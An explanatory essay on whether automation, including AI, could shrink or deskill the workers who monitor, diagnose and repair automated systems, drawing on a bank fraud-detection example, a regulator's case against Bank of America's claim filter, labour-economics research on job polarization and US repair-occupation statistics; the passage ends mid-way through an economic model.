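# Will automation erode the workforce that oversees and repairs automated systems?

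## Who oversees and repairs automated systems?

Human oversight means monitoring an automated system, judging its outputs, and stopping, correcting or repairing it when needed. Banks, hospitals, power companies and government offices employ people to do this, though seldom under that name. These people answer help lines, sort alerts, read logs, test software and replace broken parts. Many learned on the job, starting with simple cases and moving on to harder ones. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now handle many of the simple cases, which raises the question of whether automation will erode the workforce that automated systems depend on.

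### One fault, from complaint to repair

Suppose a bank uses a statistical model to detect fraud. The model compares each card payment with past frauds and gives it a score, and the bank blocks any payment whose score passes a threshold. One night, a company that forwards payments from shops to the bank changes how it fills in the country field of its records. The model then treats thousands of domestic payments as foreign and gives them higher scores. By morning, the bank is blocking customers' grocery purchases.

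Suppose a bank's fraud detector starts blocking too many good payments. Nothing in it has broken, so no alarm sounds, and customers are the first to notice. They call the bank, and a customer service representative confirms their identity, releases the payment and closes the case. This is first-tier work, the first handling of alerts, tickets or complaints before harder cases pass to more experienced staff. Any fraud detector blocks some good payments, so each call looks like an ordinary mistake. The bank learns of the fault only when somebody realises that too many callers have the same problem and reports it to a manager. *Computer Support Specialists*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' guide to the occupation, includes such reporting among a support worker's duties, which cover telling colleagues and managers about major problems and customers' recurring concerns.

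A data analyst then sorts through the complaints by pulling a sample of blocked payments and separating the fraudulent ones from the legitimate ones. A security analyst looks for signs that an outsider has tampered with the records, since many false alarms can hide a real theft. To find the cause, the data analyst charts the share of payments blocked by hour and supplier, and sees that it jumped at two in the morning for only one supplier. A system administrator, who runs the bank's servers, confirms from the logs that the bank changed nothing that night, then opens the incoming records and finds that the country codes have changed from two letters to three.

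The bank can raise the threshold for that supplier straight away, though this will let some fraud through. Meanwhile, a developer writes a few lines of code to translate the new codes. A software tester runs the corrected system on old payments, including known frauds, to check that it still blocks what it should, and the administrator puts it into service. If the problem had been a card reader or a failing disk, a maintenance technician would have replaced the part. In factories and power stations, technicians do much of the repair.

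Someone should check the finished system, preferably someone who did not build it. The Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators describe this work in *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is chiefly for banks with over $30 billion in assets. They say sound practice includes testing a model's reliability, usually before its first use, then comparing its outputs with what actually happened and watching for changes in customers, data or markets that worsen its performance. They also describe "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective, and have the standing to get it changed. Internal auditors examine whether the bank does all this rigorously, and generally do not repeat the tests. The guidance is not binding, and it excludes generative AI, which produces text, code or images, and AI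 agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, because the regulators consider both new and fast-changing. For such systems, people increasingly talk about AI audits, which are structured examinations of an AI system or its developer against stated criteria, by someone able to test the evidence.

Bank of America removed most of the people from one such chain in 2020. It issued prepaid debit cards for unemployment benefits in 12 states. When a cardholder reported that someone else had taken money, the bank's investigators might compare the place of the transaction with the cardholder's home, look at cash machine footage or contact the cardholder. Reports surged that summer. According to the *Consent Order* (2022) issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, the bank replaced those steps with an automated filter on 28 September 2020. If a report matched any of three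 indicators, the bank automatically rejected it and generally froze the account. The bank had acknowledged in an internal presentation that month that identifying fraud would take a detailed review of specific accounts, which "given the volume, is unmanageable". It used the filter to reject about 188,000 reports from people the CFPB counts as wrongly refused.

Those people had few ways to get the mistake corrected. Through September 2020, fewer than 300 contract workers took such reports for the whole country, and callers that autumn waited over an hour on average. The bank sent Californians with frozen accounts to the state employment department, which in August had been resolving 1% of its incoming calls. Until March 2021, the bank made exceptions in California only for hardship complaints that reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the press. For about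 two months, the filter also failed to freeze the accounts that the bank meant it to freeze.

The bank had a real problem to solve, because criminals were filing false reports at the same time, as the CFPB acknowledged in *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement*. Without admitting or denying the findings, the bank consented to an order that forbids it to reject these reports or freeze these accounts based solely on a filter's result. Three flags are much cruder than a model that scores payments, and they might not count as a "model" under the 2026 guidance, which excludes simple rule-based software. But the more sophisticated detector also needs the work that the bank removed, which was sorting and investigating complaints.

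### Middle-skill jobs and mid-level workers

The people in the example earn very different wages. The table gives Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for May 2024, when the median wage for all US occupations was $49,500. It omits data analysts and maintenance technicians because they work under too many job titles for a single figure.

| Part in the example | Occupation | Usual entry education | Median annual pay |
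|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the calls | Customer service representatives | High school diploma | $42,830 |
| Diagnoses users' problems, reports recurring ones | Computer user support specialists | Some college courses | $60,340 |
| Tests and troubleshoots the network | Computer network support specialists | Associate's degree | $73,340 |
| Reads the logs, installs the repair | Network and computer systems administrators | Bachelor's degree | $96,800 |
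| Rules out an attack | Information security analysts | Bachelor's degree | $124,910 |
| Writes and tests the repair | Software developers, quality assurance analysts and testers | Bachelor's degree | $131,450 |

A middle-skill occupation pays near the middle of the wage distribution and usually requires some training beyond school but not an advanced degree. User support fits this description well, but security analysis pays two and a half times the general median wage, too much to qualify. Economists watch middle-skill occupations because of job polarization, in which the shares of high-wage and low-wage jobs grow while the share of middle-wage jobs falls.

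"Mid-level" describes the career stage between entry-level staff and senior experts, when a worker has enough experience to diagnose faults and judge exceptions alone. A help-desk technician with six years' experience who takes the cases colleagues can't solve is a mid-level worker in a middle-skill occupation. A new recruit at the same desk is in the same occupation but is not mid-level, and a security analyst with six years' experience is mid-level in a high-wage occupation. Pay within an occupation partly reflects these stages. O*NET OnLine's *National Wages 15-1232.00* shows that in 2025 the lowest-paid tenth of user support specialists earned $40,980 or less and the highest-paid tenth $100,540 or more, though region and employer account for part of the gap.

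Beginners become experienced workers by moving through a sequence of jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that many support specialists advance from that middle-skill occupation to better-paid work as security analysts, system administrators or software developers. If the support desk shrinks, a shortage might therefore appear years later among analysts and administrators, even if their own jobs have not been automated.

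### What a machine can take over

The share of the bank's work that a machine could do depends partly on how much of it people can put into words. A task is routine if it follows rules that people can write down and program, such as releasing a blocked payment once the caller has passed an identity check. Deciding that forty minor-looking complaints amount to one serious fault is much less routine. This distinction matters less than it once did, because modern AI systems learn from examples and can do some tasks for which nobody has written the rules.

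Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain by doing the work and cannot fully write down. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, describes it as understanding that comes from taking part and often goes undocumented. The bank's administrator may suspect the right supplier within minutes because of its past careless updates, yet have trouble explaining the hunch to a new colleague. Early builders of expert systems, which apply rules drawn from human specialists, ran into this difficulty. Thomas Davenport and Jeanne Harris recalled in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Automated Decision Making Comes of Age* that extracting and maintaining the knowledge of experienced decision makers had proved harder than anyone expected.

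An occupation's AI exposure is a measure of how many of its tasks AI could do (theoretical exposure) or is being used for (observed exposure). The two can differ widely, since a firm may not use AI for every task it can do. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' ten-year job forecasts, *Employment Projections* (2026), published in August 2026, introduced categories that compare occupations on both. Neither kind of exposure shows whether jobs will be lost. A support job in which AI drafts every reply is highly exposed, but the employer might dismiss half the staff, answer twice as many customers, or give the staff harder cases. The European Training Foundation (2026), an EU agency concerned with skills and employment, therefore distinguishes studies of theoretical exposure from studies of what has actually happened to employment.

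### Three routes of erosion

The most visible way automation can erode this workforce is by eliminating jobs. For example, a bank buys software that answers complaints and reads logs, then cuts the staff who support its fraud detector from a hundred to thirty. Employment statistics will include the loss, but they may not show whether the seventy who left were doing oversight or other work.

Workers can lose skill even if their number stays the same. Suppose a bank's software proposes a cause for every fault and is right nineteen times in twenty. An analyst reads and approves each proposal. After a few years, the analyst may no longer be able to find the cause in the twentieth case, the only one where the bank needed an analyst. This is called deskilling, which means losing a skill, or failing to acquire it, because a machine does the work that would exercise it. Payroll records cannot reveal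 deskilling, but a test might, or a serious fault that the software misdiagnoses.

The bank might instead keep its experienced staff, who remain busy and good at their work, and stop hiring beginners. For some time the wage bill falls and nothing seems wrong. Then the administrator who knew the careless supplier retires, and nobody has spent the preceding years in the junior posts that would have trained a replacement. The bank cannot quickly make up those years of practice.

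These routes can occur together or separately. A bank might cut its first-tier staff by half and still train enough successors if the remaining juniors saw a good range of faults. It might also hire as many juniors as ever but let software do all their diagnosing, so that they learned little. The remedies differ too. Protecting jobs doesn't help an analyst who is out of practice, while regular drills would help that analyst without producing a successor.

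### An old worry and its recent forms

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can deprive operators of the practice they need to take over when it fails. By the early 2000s, software was granting loans, pricing seats and rerouting trucks, often with no person involved, which raised the question of who would succeed the people overseeing it. In "Decision Evolution", a column in *CIO*, a magazine for technology managers, Davenport predicted that such systems would leave far fewer entry-level jobs requiring judgment and computation, because automating those jobs was easier and cheaper than sending them abroad.

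Davenport and Harris took the argument further in their article for MIT Sloan Management Review. They warned that as the lower ranks thinned, companies might struggle to find people with the skill and experience to maintain the next wave of automated decision systems. They wrote that it was "by no means clear" where companies would find "tomorrow's experts". The article appeared in the summer of 2005, according to Davenport's *Curriculum Vitae*, and Andrews (2005) quoted the warning in a blog post, *"no touch" service*, on 25 August that year. Davenport's much later online essay, *AI and the Entry-Level Problem*, quotes the passage but wrongly dates it to 2013. Davenport and Harris were therefore writing about systems built largely on rules and statistics, well before software could hold a conversation or write code.

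Andrews also pointed to Davenport's concession in the article that hospital managers punished doctors and nurses for overriding automated decisions. Overseers who risk punishment for stepping in may not do so, even if they have all the necessary skill.

Davenport returned to the subject because generative AI can do a large share of the tasks that employers usually give to beginners. The chief information officer of a large financial company told Davenport that its executives were discussing changing its workforce from a pyramid, with many junior employees at the base, to a diamond, with far fewer juniors, more mid-level experts and the same number of senior executives. Davenport asked how the company would find mid-level experts in future if it hired so few juniors. The officer did not know, and neither did anyone else Davenport had asked.

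Rohde explains more fully how a firm could get there without anyone intending it. AI produces plausible work, and managers infer that it has replaced the ability behind the work, so they hire less and run leaner teams. Problems then build up unnoticed as the remaining staff spend more time checking the machine's output, departing staff take tacit knowledge with them, and fewer apprentices come in. Rohde calls the early misjudgement "masking" and the later loss "erosion", and compares the process to running up a debt. Rohde draws on other researchers' findings, mostly about software development, and does not measure how far the process has gone.

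## What did earlier automation do to middle-skill jobs?

When Davenport and Harris asked in 2005 where tomorrow's experts would come from, offices and factories had been computerising for about thirty years. In most rich countries, middle-wage jobs had become a smaller share of all jobs, and many economists blamed computers. Much oversight work, such as taking complaints, checking records and repairing machines, pays middling wages, so this history is the nearest precedent for how AI might affect such work.

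### Why computers took over routine tasks

The usual explanation comes from *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003). Economists already knew that firms with computers tended to employ more graduates, and they called the technology "skill-biased". Autor and colleagues thought this label explained nothing, so they asked what computers do. They started from the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns by following instructions punched into cards. Like the loom, a modern computer carries out stored instructions quickly and accurately, but a programmer must first specify what it should do in every situation.

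Computers therefore suited routine tasks. Machines had been taking over routine manual tasks since the Industrial Revolution, and computers extended this to jobs such as moving a windscreen into place on an assembly line. Computers could also do routine mental work because they could store and manipulate information. In the nineteenth century, new machinery had increased the demand for clerks. Computers also gave firms more information to process, but they could process it themselves, so they took over much of the work of bookkeepers, cashiers and telephone operators.

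Other tasks were hard to automate because nobody could write down the rules for doing them. Most adults can drive through city traffic or read a scrawled cheque, but they cannot say exactly how they do it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, whom Autor and colleagues quote, wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". This tacit knowledge protected two groups of workers. Managers, engineers and lawyers do abstract tasks, which call for analysis, judgment or persuasion. Drivers, cleaners and carers do manual tasks that look simple but require workers to adjust constantly to their surroundings.

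Cheap computing also made abstract work more valuable. A manager decides better with up-to-date market information, and a lawyer argues better after a full search of past cases. Autor and colleagues expressed this with a simple equation for total output, Q:

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

Here R is routine labour, C is the routine work that computers do, N is nonroutine labour, and β, between 0 and 1, is the weight of nonroutine work in production. R and C are added because people and computers can do the same routine work, so no employer will pay a person more for it than a computer would cost. Their sum is multiplied by N, so an hour of nonroutine work produces more when more routine work is done alongside it.

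If β is one half and the price of computing halves, pay for a given amount of routine work also halves and pay for nonroutine work doubles. Some people who can do either then switch to nonroutine work, so fewer people do routine work even though more of it gets done. The equation leaves out manual tasks such as driving and cleaning, because computers of that time neither replaced the people who did them nor helped them much.

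To test the idea, Autor and colleagues matched the US Department of Labor's ratings of what each occupation requires to census and survey records for 1960 to 1998. They scored each type of task on a scale where the 1960 average was 50. Between 1970 and 1998, routine mental tasks fell by 8.7 points and routine manual tasks by 4.3, while analytical tasks rose by 6.8 and tasks that involve managing or communicating with people rose by 11.5. Both kinds of routine task had been growing in the 1960s, before computers were common, which makes their later decline harder to attribute to a longer trend. Industries that relied more on routine tasks in 1960 later used more computers, although this accounted for only about a tenth of the variation between industries.

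Counts of job titles miss part of the change. By the same estimates, computerisation accounts for 60% of the shift in demand towards graduates between 1970 and 1998, and almost half of that effect came from new tasks within occupations whose names stayed the same. A bookkeeper in 1998 might have spent much less time adding up columns than one in 1970, and more time finding out why two columns didn't match.

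### The shrinking middle

*Lousy and Lovely Jobs* (Goos and Manning, 2004) showed that routine jobs cluster in the middle of the wage distribution. In the middle third of US jobs by pay, 63% of workers were in occupations that needed more routine mental work than average, a higher proportion than in the top or bottom third. Bookkeeping and skilled factory work follow rules but also demand precision, so they never paid the lowest wages. Filling shelves needs only the hand-eye coordination that nearly everyone has, but it was extremely hard to automate. If computers replace routine work, they should therefore reduce the number of middle-wage jobs and spare the highest- and lowest-paid ones.

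Goos and Manning looked for this job polarization in Britain by ranking about 370 occupations by their median pay in 1979 and tracking employment in them until 1999. Employment grew considerably in the best-paid fifth of jobs, grew slightly in the worst-paid tenth, and fell in the middle. The number of finance professionals and care assistants rose, while the number of clerks and skilled manufacturing workers fell. The pattern held when they counted hours instead of people and when they analyzed men and women separately, so neither part-time work nor the growing number of working women could explain it.

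Pay did not fit the routine-task explanation well. If demand was rising for the worst-paid jobs and falling for middling ones, pay at the bottom should have caught up with the middle, but it fell further behind. Goos and Manning admitted this was a problem. In the journal version of their paper, *Lousy and lovely jobs* (2007), they still preferred the routine-task explanation to the older one about skill, but allowed that other factors might matter.

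The same pattern appeared in 16 Western European countries between 1993 and 2010. *Explaining job polarization* (Goos, Manning and Salomons, 2014) attributes much of it to automating routine tasks and moving work abroad. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reports in *What is happening to middle-skill workers?* that middle-skill occupations in its average member fell from about 42% of employment in the mid-1990s to 32% in 2016–18, while high-skill ones rose from 35% to 43% and low-skill ones from 24% to 27%.

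In most of these countries, the number of middle-skill jobs held roughly steady until the financial crisis of 2008, and their share fell because the number of other jobs grew. For oversight, the number of workers matters more than their share, although a constant number of technicians may still be too few if they have more and more machines to look after.

In the United States, David Autor and David Dorn studied low-paid services such as cleaning, security and food service. They argued that computers removed routine jobs held by people without degrees, who then crowded into service jobs that computers could not do. Employment and wages in service occupations both rose between 1980 and 2005, which Autor and Dorn took as a sign of growing demand. Mishel, Shierholz and Schmitt (2013) replied in *Don't Blame the Robots* that these occupations were too small to explain much, at less than 13% of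 employment in 2007, only 2.1 percentage points more than in 1979. They also argued that the timing was wrong, because service wages rose in the late 1990s, when the occupations' share of employment was flat, and fell in the 2000s, when that share grew.

### What the critics dispute

Economists usually demonstrate polarization with a chart that plots occupations' employment growth against their pay. If middle-wage occupations grew least, a curve through the points should form a U. Mishel and colleagues redrew these charts with a different US survey and found no U in important cases. The curve always fitted the points poorly because occupations with similar pay had grown at very different rates, so pay was a poor predictor of an occupation's growth. In the 2000s, only low-wage occupations increased their share of employment.

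They also traced the decline of middle-wage occupations back to at least 1950, too early for computers to have been the only cause. This seems to conflict with the finding that routine tasks were still growing in the 1960s, but both could be true, since one measures what jobs pay and the other measures what people do in them.

Autor's own later figures supported the critics about the 2000s. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, reported in *Broadening Agreement That Job Polarization Wasn’t Present in the United States* that the figures showed no relative growth in the best-paid fifth of US occupations between 1999 and 2007. Autor wrote that the U-shaped curve of job growth had come "increasingly to resemble a downward ramp", but still held that computerisation had contributed strongly to polarization.

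A more basic objection is that the statistics are inconsistent over time. The US Census Bureau redefines occupations every ten years, and the changes in 2000 were so large that researchers could not reliably link the figures from before and after. When Hunt and Nunn (2019) allowed for this break in *Is Employment Polarization Informative about Wage Inequality and Is Employment Really Polarizing?*, they found that low-wage occupations had gained share only from 2002 to 2012. Computers had spread through offices long before that, so Hunt and Nunn rejected computerisation as the cause. An earlier study, *Job Polarization in the U.S.*, had also found that the 1990s looked much like the 1980s when occupations were defined consistently, although economists had thought that polarization set the 1990s apart.

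Hunt and Nunn then sorted workers by their own pay instead of their occupation's average. They divided the US workforce of 1979 into four equal groups by pay and adjusted the boundaries only for inflation. By 2018, the top group had grown from 25% to 35% of workers, and the bottom group had shrunk to 18%. Much of this shift happened because workers had become older and better educated. Hunt and Nunn estimate that the bottom group would have grown considerably if age and education had stayed at their 1979 levels.

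Employment also shifted toward better-paid occupations in much of Europe. Across Germany, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom, the best-paid occupations grew from 20% of employment in the early 1990s to about 30% in 2015, according to a comparison published on the economics website VoxEU. The share in the worst-paid occupations fell in every country except the UK. The comparison captured a large loss of poorly paid jobs because it included farm workers, whom many studies leave out.

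Even in the UK, most of the growth was in higher-skill occupations. Over three decades, the share of employees in middling occupations fell by 19 percentage points, while the share in higher-skill ones rose by 16 points and the share in lower-skill ones by three, according to a summary of Andrea Salvatori's study on the public-sector news site Wired-Gov. The growing supply of graduates accounted for a third of the decline in the middle, which suggests that computers were not the only cause.

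Evidence covering a longer period supports this. Liu et al. (2025) compared the wording of patents with descriptions of workers' tasks to see which occupations each new technology affected. According to their abstract, reproduced in Lewis's *Real Work* (2025), technological progress in the twentieth century consistently raised demand for occupations that paid more and required more education.

These objections weaken the claim that computers made low-paid work grow, though Mishel and colleagues mainly disputed the further claim that this explains wage inequality. The critics agree with Autor that the share of employment in middle-wage occupations fell, but disagree with him about when and why it fell and which occupations grew instead.

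The bigger difficulty for oversight is that the "middle-skill" category combines jobs with very different prospects. In *Job market polarization and U.S. worker skills*, published by Brookings, the economist Harry Holzer divided them into two groups. Construction, production and clerical jobs that required little education were declining fast in the United States. Jobs that required some education or training after high school were growing steadily, including those in health care and mechanical maintenance and repair. Employers complained that they could not fill some of these growing jobs, though many had done little to raise pay or train people.

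By this division, clerical work such as checking records by hand was declining, while technical work such as repairing card readers was growing. The OECD names information technology support among the high-skill occupations that grew, although user support in the United States pays only somewhat more than the overall median wage. Earlier automation therefore removed many of the jobs that involved handling information by fixed rules and added jobs for some of those who looked after machines, without shrinking the oversight workforce as a whole.

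### The pattern since about 2015

The US labor market is no longer polarizing, if it ever was. In *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (2024), Deming, Ong and Summers divided occupations into three groups by average pay. Between 2016 and 2022, the low-paid and middle-paid groups' shares of employment each fell by about two percentage points, and the high-paid group's share rose by slightly more than four. Low-paid service work had stopped growing in the early 2010s, probably because employing people had become more expensive. Shops employed 850,000 fewer sales workers in 2023 than in 2013, even though the economy had added more than 19 million jobs.

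Deming and colleagues disagree with the critics about the decade before. They find strong polarization between 2000 and 2010, with large gains at the top, whereas Autor's figures show no gains there up to 2007 and only small ones afterwards. Both sets of figures show the middle shrinking. Some of the difference may arise because Deming and colleagues use three groups, which are much broader than Autor's fine ranking of occupations, and measure across the whole decade.

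The decline of office work has accelerated. Office and administrative support's share of US employment fell by 12% in the decade to 2012 and by 22% in the next. Meanwhile, jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics rose from 6.5% of employment in 2010 to nearly 10% in 2024, with about 60% of that growth in computing occupations such as software development. Deming and colleagues describe a shift in white-collar work from "routine monitoring and categorizing" towards strategy and decisions, though they suspect that some new managers do the same work under a more senior title.

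Monitoring and categorising are a large part of oversight, especially first-tier work. The people who sorted the bank's complaints were doing this kind of work. Much of the decline came before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so generative AI cannot have caused that part. But online retailers used older forms of AI to predict what customers would buy, and Deming and colleagues think this contributed to the loss of shop jobs.

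### Fewer beginners

Middle-skill occupations shrank mostly because too few beginners joined to replace those who retired, rather than because workers were dismissed, according to an OECD analysis of labour surveys, mostly European, from 1994 to 2018. Among people born before 1970, 32.8% were in middle-skill occupations at the age of 25 to 29, compared with 26.5% of those born later. The gap changed little as the two generations grew older, so most of it was there when they started work.

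Except in the years around the financial crisis, people did not leave middle-skill jobs faster than before, and those who left went to much the same destinations. The table gives average yearly percentage rates of hiring into and leaving middle-skill occupations for the European countries in the OECD data.

| Workers | 1995–2000 | 2001–2007 | 2008–2012 | 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30, hired | 31.5 | 31.5 | 29.1 | 34.4 |
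| Under 30, left | 32.3 | 32.2 | 36.2 | 33.7 |
| 30 and over, hired | 10.2 | 10.4 | 9.8 | 11.3 |
| 30 and over, left | 9.7 | 10.5 | 12.6 | 10.2 |

Young people change jobs often, so their hiring and departure rates are both high. In the crisis their hiring fell and their departures jumped, and middle-skill occupations lost about 7% of their younger workers a year, compared with about 3% of their older ones. Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that most of the US decline in middle-skill work also happened in recessions. Holzer reports their argument that employers use downturns to reorganise work permanently. A slow decline in recruitment can therefore become a sudden one, and the old jobs may not return when the economy recovers.

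Some young people had found better jobs. More of them had degrees, and the share working in high-skill occupations at age 25 to 29 rose from 22.9% in the older generation to 30.7% in the younger. But education explains only part of the change, because people without degrees also became less likely to start in middle-skill jobs and more likely to start in low-skill ones. In Sweden, Germany, Norway and Denmark, by contrast, people with a mid-level education became considerably more likely to hold high-skill jobs. These countries put a lot of effort into vocational training, but the OECD did not test whether that was the reason.

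The OECD also suggests, cautiously, that fewer people now move up from middle-skill to high-skill occupations. In the older generation, the share in middle-skill work fell slightly with age while the share in high-skill work rose, but in the younger generation the middle-skill share stayed flat. Many support workers have become administrators or security analysts by moving up this way. If such moves are becoming rarer, the supply of experienced overseers could fall even while support desks remain fully staffed.

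When an occupation shrinks because fewer people enter it, the decline is often harmless. Once a computer adds up the columns, a bank no longer needs new workers who can do it by hand. This becomes a problem only if the bank still needs people for the harder work those workers would have gone on to do.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Some of this history should carry over to AI, which takes over tasks as earlier software did. The effect on employment depends partly on how much more of a service people want once it becomes cheaper. Deming and colleagues give farming as the classic case where demand grew too little to preserve jobs, since people can eat only so much. They expect education and health care to fare better because people want more of both as they grow richer. Demand for oversight could grow or stay flat. A bank that can investigate faults cheaply might start to monitor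 systems it used to leave alone, or it might keep the saving.

According to research by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, cited by Deming and colleagues, the greatest danger to workers comes from "so-so" technologies, which replace people without making the work much more productive. Their example is the self-service checkout. Bank of America's fraud filter might be another, since it saved investigators' time by rejecting valid reports.

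The speed of past change is a less reliable guide to future automation. Deming and colleagues measured how much each group of occupations gained or lost as a share of US employment in each decade, and added up the changes. By this measure, occupations changed less from 1990 to 2017 than in any other period since 1880, and much less than from 1940 to 1970, when farm work was disappearing. A technology that changed work faster than computers did would give occupations less time to shrink through retirement.

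Deming and colleagues expect the effects of AI to take decades, as those of steam and electricity did. Electricity powered only half of US factory capacity in the early 1920s, about forty years after Edison's light bulb. Factories had to reorganise their buildings and machinery to get the most out of electric power, whereas a bank can run an AI system on its own or rented computers. The bank would still have to reorganise its work, but the effects of AI may not take as long.

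AI differs most clearly from earlier automation in which tasks are safe from it. Autor and colleagues wrote in 2003 that tasks demanding flexibility, creativity and complex communication did "not (yet)" lend themselves to computers. They noted that some software could learn to recognise patterns from examples, but said it had played little part in the computer revolution up to then. Language programs of the time stumbled over idioms and ungrammatical sentences. AI systems now handle both easily, and they also read handwriting, drive through city traffic and write persuasive arguments. Tacit knowledge no longer protects a task from automation if a machine can learn that knowledge from recorded examples.

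AI can therefore take on tasks in well-paid work that earlier automation made more valuable. Deming and colleagues mention systems that predict legal liability from a contract's wording or spot disease in medical images, and cite research finding that machine learning could take over tasks in low-, middle- and high-paid occupations. Among the bank's staff, the security analyst and the software developer earn the most, and much of their work is analysis and coding.

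In the equation, earlier computers added only to R, the routine term, and so raised the value of N, the nonroutine term. AI adds to N as well. If AI could do a nonroutine task as well as a person, employers would pay people no more for that task than the AI costs, as happened with routine work. People would gain only from tasks that AI does badly and that become more useful when AI does the rest. Autor and colleagues counted "responding to discrepancies" among the tasks for which computers raised demand. Finding out why a fraud detector has started to block good customers is one such task, but whether AI also raises demand for it depends on how well AI can do it alone.

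Young people also have fewer alternatives now. When openings in clerical and factory work declined, much of the generation affected started instead in higher-skilled jobs that computers helped people do. If AI also does the first tasks of a junior analyst or developer, starting in those jobs will not protect beginners. The bank could then lose its beginners on the help desk and in the analysts' office in the same years.

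## Did earlier automation create or destroy jobs for those who tend the machines?

A common reassurance about automation is that machines need people to run and repair them. A bank that replaces clerks with software, for example, would at least need more people to maintain it. The United States is a good place to check this because its government has counted mechanics, repairers and support workers for decades, and economists have studied factories and banks that automated.

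### Machine operators in valve factories

Skilled machinists once made pipe valves on tools they guided by hand, but by 2002 nearly nine in ten American valve plants had at least one computer-controlled metal-cutting machine. For *How Does Information Technology Affect Productivity?*, Bartel, Ichniowski and Shaw (2007) visited five plants and then surveyed 212 about what had changed since 1997.

A new machine could do the work of several older ones. One plant needed seven machines to make a typical valve in 1980 and only two in 2002. Operators spent less time positioning the metal and changing cutting tools, but they still had to program the machine, make a trial valve and find the error if it came out wrong. Most plants told Bartel and colleagues that problem-solving, programming, computing and engineering knowledge had become more important for operators, and plants that had bought new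 machines were more likely to say this.

Setting up for each new valve was the most skilled part of the job, and the machines made it faster, which could have reduced the need for skill. At one plant, using one fewer machine to make a valve cut about 56 minutes from a setup that typically took over eight hours. But faster setups also made it cheaper to produce small batches to customers' own designs. Plants that bought the machines tended to shift toward this work, which gave them more setups to do.

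Few plants looked for these skills in new recruits. 9% required operators to have a technical certificate or an apprenticeship, while 71% asked for a high school diploma. Plants that bought new machines were more likely to start their own technical training.

The same machines removed many other jobs. On average, plants that bought them gained one operator of computer-controlled machines and lost 14 other production workers. Plants that bought none had no significant change in either group. The figures for operators come from only 113 plants. The survey also could not include plants that had closed by 2002, so the industry may have lost more jobs than these averages suggest. Bartel and colleagues relied on managers' opinions about skill rather than testing the operators. *International Differences in the Adoption and Impact of New Information Technologies* (2009) repeated the study in Britain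 and found the same link between new machines and demand for problem-solving.

### Mechanics and repairers since 2002

The table compares the workforce that repairs machines in 2002 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2003) and May 2025 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). Pay is the annual average, not adjusted for inflation.

| Occupation | Jobs, 2002 | Jobs, 2025 | Pay, 2002 | Pay, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
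| Industrial machinery mechanics | 179,640 | 439,640 | $39,410 | $68,460 |
| Machinery maintenance workers | 90,500 | 60,020 | $33,750 | $64,610 |
| Millwrights | 67,900 | 40,330 | $42,630 | $69,780 |
| Computer, cash-machine and office-machine repairers | 135,380 | 65,600 | $34,810 | $50,880 |

The number of industrial machinery mechanics more than doubled, though some of this growth may be due to reclassification. *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* separated mechanics from millwrights, who install and move heavy machinery, and from machinery maintenance workers, who "perform only routine tasks". A later definition of mechanics does not exclude millwrights. Combining the three occupations largely avoids this problem, and their total still rose by 60%, from about 338,000 to 540,000.

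It is less clear whether the growth has continued. FRED's *Employed full time* (2026) shows the number of full-time machinery mechanics falling from 426,000 in 2021 to 302,000 in 2025. This data series is based on government interviews with households, while the table's figures come from employers. Household surveys reach few people in any one trade, so their yearly figures are noisy, but a fall this large is hard to dismiss. The earlier growth is better established, since the bureau's count had already reached 292,470 in May 2011.

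By contrast, after rising to 144,370 in May 2003, the number of people repairing computers, cash machines and office machines fell to 111,690 in May 2011, 91,930 in May 2020 and 65,600 in 2025.

### Why one kind of repair grew and the other shrank

The amount of repair work depends on three things:

Repair hours = number of machines × faults per machine × hours per fault

Adding machines adds to repair work only if breakdowns per machine and hours per repair don't fall enough to offset the larger number of machines. Suppose a company doubles its number of machines, but each breaks down half as often and each repair takes a quarter less time. The company then needs a quarter fewer repair hours.

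In factories, the first number probably had the larger effect. For example, no valve plants had automatic inspection equipment in 1980, but about a third had it by 2002. Factory machines are also expensive and hard to move, and one stopped machine can hold up a production line, so it makes sense to keep a mechanic nearby.

The number of computers and printers also grew, but the repair work per machine fell. More reliable equipment needs fewer repair visits. Software that lets technicians diagnose faults remotely also reduces the need for visits, according to the careers guide Vault. If a new printer costs less than a few hours of a technician's time, few offices will repair the old one. Technicians may also replace a whole circuit board, which takes less time and skill than finding the failed component on it. The job counts don't show how much each of these causes contributed. Other small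 repair trades face a similar decline, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects camera repair to be among the fastest-shrinking occupations.

Remote diagnosis also moves the work of finding faults to other people, often support specialists at desks. The bureau counted 478,560 computer support specialists in 2002 and 863,380 in 2025. The comparison is rough because the bureau split the occupation into user support and network support between those years, but the increase is more than five times the number of repair jobs lost. Employers therefore needed more people overall to look after computers.

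### Losing easy tasks and losing expert tasks

An occupation can shrink while its work becomes harder, or grow while its work becomes easier. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) illustrates this with two kinds of clerk whose routine tasks computers took over. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of accounting clerks in the United States fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical hourly pay, after inflation, rose from about $13 to $18. The number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 540,000 to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from about $14 to $12.

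The difference lay in the tasks that remained. Computers took over simple bookkeeping from accounting clerks, who were left with more of the problems that required training. Stock clerks lost the harder tasks, such as compiling inventories and working out prices, to computers and kept the counting and shelving.

Autor and Thompson turn this into a model by ranking all expert tasks from 0 to 1 according to the expertise they demand. A worker with expertise e can do any task up to e, but none above it. Machines can do every task up to a level I, which rises over time. Each occupation also includes some tasks that anyone can do and that machines cannot. Workers must do every task in their occupation that machines don't do. If its hardest task is h, a worker can therefore enter only if:

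h ≤ max(e, I)

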